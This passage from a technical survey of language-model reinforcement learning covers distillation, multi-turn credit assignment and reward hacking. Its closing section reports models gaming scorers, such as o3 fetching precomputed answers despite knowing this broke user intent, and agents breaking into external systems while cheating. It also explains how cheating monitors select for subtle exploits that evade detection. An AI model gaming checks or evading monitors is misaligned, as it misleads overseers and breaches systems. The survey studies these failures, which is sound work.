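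This suggests using the two methods in sequence. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, did this for cases where problems with checkable answers are scarce. They used the problems to train an 8-billion-parameter teacher with reinforcement learning, then distilled it into a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The student reached 79.3% on MATH, compared with 75.9% when trained directly with GRPO. Distilling from the same teacher before its reinforcement learning did worse than direct GRPO, so a larger teacher alone was not enough. The comparison holds the final model's size fixed, but the sequence also requires training the larger model.

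### A model as its own teacher

The most capable models have no stronger model to teach them. Two papers from January 2026 proposed letting a model grade its own attempt after showing it information it did not have when it wrote the attempt.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced SDPO, which uses feedback such as an error message. The model first writes a program without help. The software then puts the feedback into the prompt and recomputes the probability of every token in the original program, without asking for a new one. With $f$ for the feedback,

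$$\hat A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, y_{<t})} .$$

In one example, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Recomputing the token probabilities with this feedback lowers them for the few tokens that contain the mistake and hardly changes the rest.

By Bayes' rule, if the model used the extra information exactly as probability theory requires, the fraction would equal the probability of $f$ after the token divided by its probability before. If $f$ is the fact that the final answer will be correct, its probability is the value of the state, so the advantage is the change in the logarithm of the value. For "6" in the little sum, this is $\log(1/0.6) \approx 0.51$, and for the "11" that follows, it is zero. An ideal model would therefore already contain the critic that PPO has to train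 separately. Real models only approximate this, and Hübotter and colleagues found larger gains with larger models.

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was right or wrong, SDPO showed the model one of its own successful attempts at the same problem. Its average accuracy was 70.2%, against 66.6% for GRPO, though GRPO scored higher on the biology questions. SDPO also worked on single problems so hard that 64 attempts had less than a 3% chance of success, finding solutions with about a third as many attempts as plain repetition. It can learn from these problems before the first success because failed attempts with the same score produce different error messages.

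Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, showed the model a written solution instead. An 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four sets of competition problems rose from 50.0% to 52.2%, compared with 51.3% for GRPO. A 1.7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with this method than with GRPO, perhaps because small models make poor use of the solution. The researchers conclude that the method matches GRPO's accuracy with far less sampling. In one comparison, it generated 8 to 12 times fewer tokens.

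Two details weaken the result. A more powerful model had written the solutions, so the data included outside help. The student's and teacher's prompts also differed in format by mistake, and the student may have learned partly from that difference.

### When a stronger teacher fails

A teacher's test scores are a poor guide to how much a student will learn from it. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with two teachers. The first was the student model after further reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap to it. The second had 7 billion parameters and scored slightly higher than the first, but the student learned nothing from it. Both the student and this larger teacher had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers.

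They then reversed the roles, making the model that had been through reinforcement learning the student and its own earlier version the teacher. The student lost everything that reinforcement learning had added. It fell to the same level when the teacher was instead the 7-billion-parameter model, which had scored slightly higher than the student.

Li and colleagues conclude that distillation works only if the teacher has learned something the student has not and the two reason in a similar way. They measure similarity as the overlap between the two models' most probable next tokens, which rose from 72% to 91% in the successful run. This overlap can be measured before training, but they infer that the teacher has new knowledge mainly from whether distillation worked, so that condition is harder to apply in advance. Fine-tuning the student on 200,000 of the teacher's answers before distillation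 made a poorly matched pair work much better. Using the prompts from the teacher's training also helped, but it made the answers less varied.

Thinking Machines used the pull towards an earlier version to reverse part of the damage from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on company documents had lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B raised the score to 83%, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents.

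The teacher's advantage also shrinks as the student's answer gets longer. Li and colleagues cut off students' answers at various points and let the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens, the teacher's success rate was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. In training, answer limits of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens worked best. With limits of 10,000 or more, the runs became unstable, starting at the ends of the answers. DAgger relies on an expert that can choose the right action in any state the learner reaches, and a language model may not be able to do that far into another model's faulty reasoning.

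### A student that outscored its teacher

Training on the student's own states can also protect the student from a bad teacher. Nie deliberately overtrained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on school-level word problems and used the damaged model as the teacher. In this version, the student wrote the beginning of an answer, the teacher briefly continued it, and the student trained on the continuation.

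| Model | Word problems | TruthfulQA | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% |
| Damaged teacher | 42.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Student of the damaged teacher | 46.6% | 27.5% | 43.0% |
| Gentle supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 29.5% | 44.4% |

The student beat its teacher on all three tests, but so did the untrained base model. Much of the student's lead may therefore be ability it never lost. Compared with the base model, the student gained 1.8 points on the word problems and lost a little elsewhere. Gentle supervised fine-tuning did at least as well on the word problems as any of Nie's on-policy runs, with almost no forgetting.

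When Nie matched only the next token at each position, accuracy on the word problems fell to 4.0%. Nie thinks this signal is too local to teach a complete solution. This isn't always true, since both Thinking Machines and Li and colleagues succeeded with single-token grades, although their student models were larger.

The damaged teacher and its student had drifted almost equally far from the base model (0.01093 and 0.01092 on Nie's measure), but the teacher lost 6.4 points averaged over TruthfulQA and MMLU, while the student lost 1.6. This suggests that distance alone doesn't explain forgetting, but the evidence is weak because the measure compares the wording of the two models' answers, not their probabilities.

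### Can a student game its teacher?

Thinking Machines call reverse KL "unhackable" because, they argue, a low divergence always means behaviour that is probable under the teacher. If the divergence is exactly zero, the student behaves just like the teacher and has gained nothing by exploiting the measure. The argument fails when the divergence is above zero, because the student's own outputs determine the states in which the two models are compared.

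Suppose the teacher gets stuck in an endless loop in one answer out of 10,000. A student that always reproduces those loops has a total divergence of $\log 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$ nats. A student that reasons sensibly for 5,000 tokens, with a divergence of 0.01 nats at each, has a total of 50 nats, so it scores worse than the student that always loops.

Loops are a common failure. Language models tend to continue a pattern, so once the text starts repeating, the teacher gives another repetition a high probability. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) reports that sixteen repetitions lowered the divergence 63-fold, and calls this "student-induced teacher hacking". *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes students that had reached an answer but then kept repeating "wait", to which the teacher still gave a high probability.

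In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), one student hit the 8,000-token limit in 99.4% of its answers, and 38% of them were severely repetitive. Its teacher hit the limit in 2.1% of its answers and gave no severely repetitive ones. The student's accuracy still rose by 5.2 points, so the test score alone would not have revealed the problem.

Averaging the grades over an answer adds another loophole. If the advantages in a 1,000-token answer add up to −50, the average is −0.05. Adding 9,000 tokens on which the models agree raises the average to −0.005 without correcting anything. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a training run in which the average advantage kept rising while answers ran into the length limit and accuracy collapsed. Adding up the grades instead would close this loophole, but the looping student would still score higher than the sensible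 one.

### Checking the teacher against the answer key

The teacher's grades show where it would have written something else, while the answer key shows whether the result was right. Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, use the key to decide when to trust the teacher. A confident teacher may find a wrong answer highly probable, or a correct answer improbable because it would have solved the problem differently. Their method compares the probabilities that the two models give to the whole answer, and trains on it only in these cases:

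- the answer is better than the group average and the teacher finds it more probable than the student does;
- the answer is no better than average and the teacher finds it less probable than the student does.

They distilled a 14-billion-parameter model into one of 1.5 billion. With answers of up to about 8,000 tokens, the average score on six tests rose from 45.6% to 53.7% with the gate and to 50.9% without it. The instruction-following score fell in both cases.

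However, the teacher assigns the student's answers a lower log-probability on average than the student does, because the average difference is minus the KL divergence. Most correct answers will therefore fail the test, and training will rely heavily on incorrect ones. The share of tokens that passed fell from about 90% to 70% during training. Akhondzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the student's growing resemblance to the teacher, but an increase in correct answers would have the same effect.

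Later methods use the key differently. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) has the teacher attempt each problem first, and switches to GRPO for problems on which the teacher is unreliable. This raised the average score on seven benchmarks by about one point. *DiffGate* (2026) keeps the teacher's grades for selected failed attempts, where GRPO does not distinguish one token from another. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) criticizes earlier combined methods for using preset rules to adjust the teacher's signal according to the verdict.

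Adding the two signals can go wrong if their sizes differ. In an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) found that the gradient from the answer key was about 10,000 times as large as the teacher's, so the teacher had almost no influence. The answers filled up with repeated checks, which the answer-key reward did not penalise, and the reward fell to 0.07. Rescaling the signals, and using the teacher's only where it did not conflict with the reward, raised the reward to 0.82.

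## Credit assignment for agents that act over many turns, 2024 to 2026

At each turn, a language-model agent writes text that ends in an action, such as a search query or a command, and outside software carries out the action and returns the result. Zhang's survey cites one programming setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. A hard competition problem in mathematics takes 10,000 to 30,000 tokens. The reward usually still comes only at the end. With GRPO, a mistaken command at turn 3 of a failed rollout gets the same penalty as the sensible work in the 60 turns after it.

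Acting in an outside environment makes an attempt harder to restart partway through. VinePPO restarts a half-finished solution from its text alone, but an agent's text does not contain the files it has changed or the contents of a database, and a web page may look different on a second visit. Even where software can restore an earlier state, starting a fresh copy of the environment can take seconds to minutes.

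An agent may also choose well and still fail because it lacked information. Zhang distinguishes bad decisions from gaps in what the agent could know, and from exploratory actions such as a search that finds nothing but was worth trying. Most current methods assign credit by results, without making these distinctions.

### A ten-turn task with one fork

Suppose an agent in a text-based household game has ten turns to put a clean mug in the coffee machine. It makes eight attempts, or rollouts. Rollouts A and B begin with the same four turns, in which the agent goes to the cupboard, opens it, takes a dirty mug and closes the door. At turn 5, the agent goes to the sink to wash the mug in A, but takes it unwashed to the coffee machine in B. A succeeds at turn 10 and B fails. In the other six rollouts, the agent searches elsewhere from turn 1 and also fails.

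The average reward is 1/8, so GRPO (without dividing by the standard deviation) gives every turn of A an advantage of +0.875 and every turn of B −0.125. B's mistake at turn 5 gets only a small penalty because the baseline is the success rate from the start of the task. By turn 5 the agent held a mug and was much more likely to succeed, so the mistake lowered its chance of success by more than 0.125.

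### Predicting the result after each turn

RUDDER, a method that Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a model to predict the final reward from the beginning of a rollout. The credit for a step is the change in this prediction:

$$c_t = \hat R(s_{0:t}) - \hat R(s_{0:t-1}).$$

If the predictions match the success rates in the mug example, they start at 0.125, rise to 0.5 when the agent goes to the cupboard, and stay at 0.5 until turn 5. They then rise to 1 in A and fall to 0 in B. Going to the cupboard earns +0.375, washing the mug earns +0.5, and skipping the wash earns −0.5.

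ArCHer, introduced by Zhou and colleagues in 2024, uses a learned value function for whole turns. Zhang describes a procedure with two levels:

1. The agent acts, and the software stores its turns in a replay buffer.
2. A critic learns from the buffer, by temporal differences, to predict the final reward for taking a given action at a given turn.
3. The current model writes new turns. The critic's prediction serves as the reward for each turn, and a policy-gradient update adjusts the tokens within it.

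In the programming set-up, information about the result would have to pass back through 64 turns instead of 131,000 tokens. The critic can also learn from old turns, because the effect of an action in a given state does not depend on which version of the model chose it. Training therefore needs fewer interactions with the environment, which are often slow. According to Zhang, in ArCHer's experiments PPO with one reward per rollout failed to learn effective behaviour over several turns, while the two-level method succeeded.

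The method depends on a critic that can tell good actions from bad ones. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary PPO critics can do this on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The researchers sampled several possible actions from the same point in a task, ran each one several times, and checked whether the critic ranked the actions in the same order as their average results. The critic's accuracy fluctuated during training and fell towards chance as the end of the task got further away. They did not test ArCHer's critic, which also has to learn from one result per rollout.

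Their remedy, SCALE, gives the critic a second output that predicts the probability of success. Changes in that probability provide an extra advantage $\hat A^S_t$, which SCALE adds to the usual one:

$$\hat A_t = \hat A^V_t + \beta\, c\, \hat A^S_t .$$

The weight $c$ is the product of two measures of how much the predictions improve on always guessing the average success rate. The two measures are equal for a predictor with no overall bias, so such a predictor gets a weight of only 1/16 if it removes a quarter of the squared error. In most settings, SCALE beat the methods it was compared with, by up to 4.1 points in success rate. If only success is rewarded, the two outputs predict nearly the same quantity, so the benefit may come mostly from how the second output is trained.

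### Comparing actions from the same state

GiGPO, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, does not use a critic. It groups turns at which the agent faced the same observation, in the same or different rollouts, and compares the rewards that followed. As in GRPO, the group's average is the baseline, but these groups contain turns instead of whole rollouts. GiGPO adds the resulting credit for each turn to the credit for the whole rollout.

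In the mug example, again without dividing by the standard deviation and without discounting, the two kinds of credit are as follows.

| Turn | Rollout-level credit for A and B | Same-state credit for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.875 and −0.125 | +0.875 and −0.125 |
| 2 to 4 | +0.875 and −0.125 | +0.5 and −0.5 |
| 5 | +0.875 and −0.125 | +0.5 and −0.5 |
| 6 to 10 | +0.875 and −0.125 | 0 and 0 |

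At turns 2 to 4, both rollouts took the same action, so their same-state credits cancel, and they cancel exactly if the agent also wrote the same text. At turn 5 the actions differ, and the same-state credit is higher for washing the mug. After that, no turn has another from the same state to compare with.

Two rollouts are weak evidence, because B might have washed the mug and then failed for another reason. The comparison becomes reliable only when many rollouts pass through the same state.

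Discounting the reward also lets GiGPO penalise wasted moves. Suppose an agent is in the same state at turns 3 and 6 and succeeds at turn 10. With a discount of 0.95 per turn, the returns are $0.95^7 \approx 0.70$ and $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$, so the action at turn 3, which led back to the same state, gets less credit than the one at turn 6.

### Judging a turn once the result is known

*Hindsight credit assignment*, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, asks how much more likely an action looks once one knows what happened later. For a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure,

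$$Q(s,a) = \frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, V(s),$$

where $h$ is the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that the rollout succeeded. At turn 5 of the mug task, the agent goes to the sink in half of the rollouts that reach that state and in all the successful ones. The ratio is 2, the value of the state is 0.5, and the expected reward for going to the sink is 1. The formula is Bayes' rule. The original method trains a separate model to estimate $h$.

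Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, published a method called HCAPO in March 2026 that uses the agent's own model instead:

1. The software puts the successful end state into the prompt and, as in self-distillation, recomputes the probabilities of the tokens in each action in one pass.
2. It takes the fifth root of the geometric mean of those probabilities, which brings the scores closer together.
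3. It divides each turn's score by the average score in the rollout and limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2.
4. It multiplies this ratio by the discounted final reward, normalises the products and adds them to the GRPO advantages. In successful rollouts, it sets negative corrections to zero.

The third step departs from the theory. The original ratio compares an action's probability once the result is known with its probability beforehand. HCAPO instead compares the probability once the result is known with the probabilities of other actions in the same rollout. A routine action that the model would have taken anyway can therefore score highly, even if knowing the result doesn't change its probability.

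HCAPO also does not identify the mistake in a failed rollout. If the reward is zero, the product in the fourth step is zero at every turn, whatever the ratio, so the agent's bad action at turn 5 of rollout B gets no more blame than a sensible one at turn 8.

On ALFWorld, the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 72.8% to 79.7%, 84.4% and 87.0% as Tan and colleagues raised the weight of the hindsight term from 0 to 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Successful shopping on WebShop also took fewer steps, with rollouts falling to an average of about 5.8, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. But the hindsight term contains a discounted reward, which favours short rollouts even if the ratio is always 1, so varying the term's weight does not separate the effect of hindsight from that of discounting.

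The model tended to undervalue preparatory actions such as opening a cupboard. Averaging each turn's credit with the next turn's raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 91.4% to 96.9%, but barely helped the smaller model.

### Mixing two kinds of credit by surprise

Same-state credit is more specific than rollout-level credit, but it may rest on only a few comparisons. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced GACA, which changes the mix from turn to turn. It measures how surprising each response was to the model that wrote it, using the average of minus the log-probability over its tokens. Dividing by the rollout's average gives a score $c_t$, and

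$$\lambda_t = \min\{0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1\}, \qquad \hat A_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,\hat A^{\text{rollout}}_t + \lambda_t\, \hat A^{\text{state}}_t .$$

A response of average surprise gets 75% of its credit from the same-state comparison, and one at least twice as surprising gets all its credit from that comparison. If the choice at turn 5 of the mug task were that surprising, B's penalty would be −0.5 instead of −0.125.

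This approach treats surprise as a sign that a turn involved a real choice, although a model can also be unsure only about wording. To test the assumption, the researchers paired a more surprising turn with a less surprising one from the same rollout, for 32 pairs in total, and sampled new responses at every turn. Two responses at the same turn led to different actions 17.9% of the time at the more surprising turns and 10.4% at the less surprising ones.

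They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld with several other ways of setting the weights.

| Credit used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Rollout-level only | 85.9% |
| Same-state only | 84.6% |
| Fixed mix, half each | 93.1% |
| Fixed mix, 75% same-state | 92.4% |
| GACA's weights, shuffled within each rollout | 88.5% |
| GACA | 96.9% |

Combining the two clearly helps. The evidence for adapting the mix is weaker, because each result comes from one training run. The shuffled weights had about the same average as the 75% mix but scored almost 4 points lower. This may be because misplaced weights do harm, or because results vary by several points from run to run.

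### Credit from the agent's own summaries

On long search tasks, the history can outgrow what a model can usefully read at once, so some agents periodically replace it with a summary. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses these summaries to assign credit. When it writes a summary, the agent must cite by number the earlier turns that supplied important evidence, and it cites turns again at the end of the task.

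Self-Credit matches similar turns across rollouts of the same task, such as searches that returned mostly the same documents, and multiplies each turn's advantage by a weight. It does this because the agent could learn to cite everything if turns earned more credit just for being cited.

| Which rollouts cite a matching turn | In a successful rollout | In a failed rollout |
|---|---|---|
| At least two successes and no failures | Largest increase | – |
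| One success and no failures | Ordinary increase | – |
| Both successes and failures | No change | No change |
| At least two failures and no successes | – | Larger penalty |
| One failure and no successes | – | No change |

If both A and B cited taking the mug, neither citation would change that turn's credit. If only A cited washing it, the washing turn would get the ordinary increase. Unlike HCAPO, Self-Credit can single out turns in failed rollouts, but only if the agent cites them and the same failure happens more than once.

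Its rules assume that turns contribute independently to the result. This is doubtful for the mug, because washing it helps only after the agent has found it. The assumption may be more reasonable when each search finds a different fact.

On BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent searches a large collection of documents for answers, Self-Credit beat the strongest other reinforcement learning method by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test had 83 questions, so these leads are about seven and five questions. Self-Credit also led by 4.9 points on GAIA and 4.7 on xBench-DeepSearch, two tests of web research.

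Two of the comparison methods, GRPO and GiGPO, had no way to shorten a long history, so any lead over them combines better credit assignment with better use of the context. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) lists this as an open problem across the field, since it is often unclear how much of an agent's ability comes from the model and how much from the software around it.

### What a text log cannot settle

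None of these methods returns to an earlier state and tries another action. Zhang argues that without doing this or making further assumptions, one may not even know whether an action helped or hurt.

Suppose a web service spends half its time in mode 1 and half in mode 2. The agent always makes call A in mode 1 and call B in mode 2, and always succeeds. The log records the call and the result but not the mode. Two different environments would produce this same log.

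| Hidden mode | Call made | Result | Other call in the first world | Other call in the second world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Success | B would succeed | B would fail |
| 2 | B | Success | A would fail | A would succeed |

In the first world, B always works and A works half the time, so choosing B over A raises the chance of success by 50 points. The same choice lowers the chance by 50 points in the second world, and no analysis of the log can show which world it came from.

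We can estimate the effect of a call by restoring the state before it and running both the call and an alternative action from there. The same policy then finishes the task in each case, and we score both results in the same way. Zhang proves that the average difference over repeated runs is an unbiased estimate. It applies to that alternative action and that policy, and changing either may change the result.

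Restored runs take a lot of compute. If the agent succeeded in 14 of 20 runs after washing the mug at turn 5 and in 4 of 20 after skipping the wash, the estimated effect of washing would be 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.14. Measuring this one choice would take 40 runs and up to 240 turns, the same number of turns as 24 complete rollouts.

Ordinary training often avoids the problem in Zhang's example. Zhang accepts that a log can be enough if the action does not depend on hidden facts that also affect the result, and if both actions occur. A model that samples its action from the recorded text meets the first condition, because the random draw cannot depend on anything outside that text. This is why REINFORCE gives the right gradient on average even when the agent cannot see the whole environment. In the web service example, the agent must have had information that the log left out.

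The difficulty returns when a method compares turns using less information than the agent had. GiGPO compares turns that have the same observation, but their histories can differ. For example, two agents may face the same closed cupboard when only one already holds a mug. If the agent with the mug goes to the sink and succeeds, GiGPO credits that move with some of the benefit of having found the mug earlier. HGPO, a later method, reduces this error by also comparing the histories.

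Zhang treats HCAPO's scores as only a model's estimates of an action's effect until someone checks them against restored runs. The scores may still improve training, but that improvement would not prove that the credit was accurate.

### Equal comparisons and larger models

Most of these methods have been tested on small models, usually from the Qwen2.5 family. The table shows published success rates.

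| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 1.5 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a critic | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 91.4% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| GACA | 96.9% | 98.2% | 81.0% | 83.6% |

The gains over GRPO are large, but the ranking of the newer methods is uncertain. Tan and colleagues copied the first three rows from earlier work, and most of HCAPO's leads over GiGPO are smaller than the variation between runs. The GACA paper quotes a higher WebShop score for the larger GiGPO model, 75.2%, which would put GiGPO ahead of HCAPO. The two papers probably quote scores from different versions of GiGPO.

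GACA's lead also depends on the set-up. The HCAPO runs lasted 150 updates, while GACA's smaller ALFWorld model was trained for 300 and its reported score comes from the best checkpoint. After 150 updates, GACA had reached 92.2%. In the same experiment, rollout-level credit alone, which is essentially GRPO, reached 85.9%, 13 points above the published GRPO score. GiGPO's score rose from 86.7% to 93.3% in another study with newer software and a longer history in the prompt. These score differences between set-ups are larger than most of the gaps between the newer methods.

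Zhang found similar problems when he audited 42 papers on credit assignment. Only 19 compared the new method with a baseline that used the same model, data and budget, and only 10 repeated training to measure how much results varied.

Computing the credit adds little training time for some of these methods. HCAPO's extra pass took 8.3% of training time, and GACA's calculations took 0.09 seconds out of about 372 per update. Other methods need extra runs from intermediate states, so comparing them at equal compute is a harder test. Zhang found no systematic study of whether a fixed amount of compute is better used for more rollouts or for finer credit, but expects finer credit to become more valuable as tasks get longer.

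The few comparisons across model sizes show no single trend. On ALFWorld, PPO with a critic scored 18 points below GRPO on the smaller model but 3 points above it on the larger one. GiGPO's lead over GRPO stayed at 13 to 14 points. Self-Credit's lead over the strongest competing method on BrowseComp-Plus shrank as model size increased from 8 to 32 billion parameters.

ALFWorld and WebShop may also suit same-state comparisons unusually well. Their prompts list the actions available at each turn, and tasks last at most 50 turns in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop, so different rollouts often reach the same state. A programming agent can write any command and change any file, so after a few dozen turns two of its rollouts will rarely be in exactly the same state, and GiGPO will have little to compare.

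## Flawed rewards in reasoning models and agents, 2025 to 2026

All these ways of dividing credit assume that the reward is correct. DeepSeek chose answer keys and test suites over learned reward models, but answer keys and tests have flaws too, and an agent that can run commands and open files has more ways to find them than a model that only writes text. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In 2025 evaluators saw it in leading models from several developers. In July 2026 agents that were trying to cheat on a test broke into another company's systems.

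### Random errors and exploitable ones

A reward can be wrong quite often without doing much harm. Suppose a test suite accepts a wrong program with probability $f_+$ and rejects a correct one with probability $f_-$, purely at random. If the model's true success rate is $p$, its expected reward is

$$p\,(1-f_-) + (1-p)\,f_+ = f_+ + (1 - f_+ - f_-)\,p .$$

With both error rates at 10%, the gradient is 80% of its correct size and points in the right direction. Training is slower and noisier, but the model can still raise its reward only by solving more problems.

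This changes if the errors depend on something the model can do. A test suite that checks ten inputs will accept a program that stores the ten expected outputs and computes nothing. If one attempt in 1,000 does this, it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the suite's error rate, so the suite looks far better than one with 10% random errors. But a model can learn to write this kind of program every time.

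### How a rare exploit takes over

Suppose 0.1% of rollouts use an exploit that always scores 1, while honest attempts score 0.2 on average. A fixed set of 500 rollouts would have a 61% chance of containing no example of the exploit, and a set of human-written solutions might never contain one. With 512 new rollouts per update, as in R1-Zero's training, the chance of at least one example within ten updates is over 99%.

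To see how fast the exploit spreads, assume that each update multiplies its odds against honest work by $e$ to the power of 0.1 times the reward gap. The gap is 0.8, so after $n$ updates

$$\frac{\text{share of exploits}}{\text{share of honest attempts}} = \frac{0.001}{0.999}\; e^{0.08\,n},$$

and the two are equally common at $n = \log(999)/0.08 \approx 86$.

| Updates | Share of rollouts that use the exploit | Average reward | Share that honestly solve the task |
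|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.20 | 20% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.24 | 19% |
| 86 | 49% | 0.59 | 10% |
| 100 | 75% | 0.80 | 5% |
| 125 | 96% | 0.97 | 1% |

For the first 50 updates, the reward curve looks like slow, ordinary progress. By update 125, the reward is nearly perfect, but the model has almost stopped solving the task.

The figure of 86 depends heavily on the assumed rule. If a single parameter controls the choice, as in the simple calculation, the plain policy gradient strengthens a rare behaviour only in proportion to how often it occurs. At the same step size, this would take about 12,700 updates. A language model's shared parameters make the real speed hard to predict, but under both rules the exploit stays rare for a long time and then spreads quickly.

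The exploit also spreads faster when the gap between its reward and that of honest work is larger. If honest work improves until it scores 0.9, the exploit spreads only an eighth as fast. On a task with no honest solution, the gap is 1 and the exploit needs 69 updates to become as likely as honest work. In GRPO, a group of 16 honest failures gives no training signal, but if one of the 16 uses the exploit, it gets an advantage of +3.87 and the others get −0.26. Filtering out groups with no signal, as DAPO does, makes this worse, because impossible tasks then stay in the batch only if an answer used the exploit.

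### What else gets the credit

If an exploit takes up 200 tokens of a 10,000-token rollout, the other 9,800 tokens get the same advantage. The effect averages out over many rollouts for tokens that were there by chance, but not for behaviour that regularly comes before an exploit.

Suppose an agent opens the scoring program's files in 2% of rollouts and finds the exploit in one out of 20 of those. If the exploit earns a reward of 1 and rollouts without it average 0.2, then rollouts that open the files average 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24. Training will make the agent open these files more often, although it usually doesn't find the exploit. The habit may then carry over to tasks where the exploit doesn't exist.

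Better credit assignment wouldn't prevent this. A perfect critic would also give about +0.04 for opening the files and +0.76 for the exploit that follows. It would remove the noise, so the model would learn to cheat from fewer rollouts.

### Cheating that instructions did not stop

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, described many examples of reward hacking, mostly from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one, o3 was asked to write a fast program and submitted one that fetched the correct answer the scorer had already computed. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies about 30% of runs, and on one task it happened in every run. METR suggests the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench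 because the model could read the whole scoring function there, although the tasks were also harder and the surrounding software differed.

These counts are probably too low. METR looked for cheating in two ways, by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. On one set of runs by an earlier Claude model, the two methods agreed on two cases. The first method missed two others, and the second missed one.

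Older examples of reward hacking often involved programs that had no way of knowing what their designers intended. That explanation doesn't fit o3. METR showed it one of its own plans to cheat and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. METR also added various instructions to the prompt for one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling the model to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with real research, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. (The scenario was somewhat contrived, and METR could not rule out that o3 would behave differently if it took the stakes to be real.)

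METR's tests do not train o3, so o3's scores on them do not change the model. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat during training, in environments similar to the tests. This is plausible, but METR could not check it directly because it had no access to the training runs.

### Why penalties can backfire

A monitor can read each rollout and remove the reward when it detects cheating, but METR warns that this still rewards cheating the monitor misses. For example, if the monitor flags 90% of obvious exploits and 10% of subtle ones, and a flagged rollout scores 0, then 10% of obvious exploits and 90% of subtle ones keep their reward.

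| Behaviour | Average reward without the monitor | Average reward with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Obvious exploit | 1 | 0.1 |
| Subtle exploit | 1 | 0.9 |

The monitor makes the reward for the obvious exploit lower than for honest work, so that exploit gradually disappears. The subtle exploit still gets a higher reward than honest work. Under the same rule as before, it would go from one rollout in 100,000 to being as common as honest work in about 164 updates. Once every rollout uses it, the monitor will flag only a tenth of the cheating.

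A heavier penalty can fix this in principle. If a flagged rollout scores below −7 instead of 0, the subtle exploit earns less on average than honest work. But if the monitor detects only 1% of subtle exploits, the score has to be below −79. A heavier penalty also makes false alarms more harmful. If the monitor wrongly flags 2% of honest rollouts, a score of −7 for each reduces the average reward for honest work from 0.2 to about 0.06.

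There is some evidence that models respond in this way. METR cites research by Baker and colleagues, among others, in which strong training pressure led models to get around the monitor instead of giving up cheating, but adds that more experiments are needed. METR prefers to use the monitor to find exploits and then repair the scoring program. A repair removes the reward for an exploit in every rollout, including those the monitor would have missed, but it takes more work and doesn't fix exploits that nobody has found.

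### One model, three estimates

Evaluators also have to decide how to score cheating, and by 2026 that decision could greatly change their results. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

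| How METR scored a detected cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | – |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

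If a training program can't recognise cheating, it in effect scores attempts the way the last row of the table does. It rewards the model as if the 270-hour estimate reflected its actual abilities, and the reward doesn't show how much of the score was earned without cheating.

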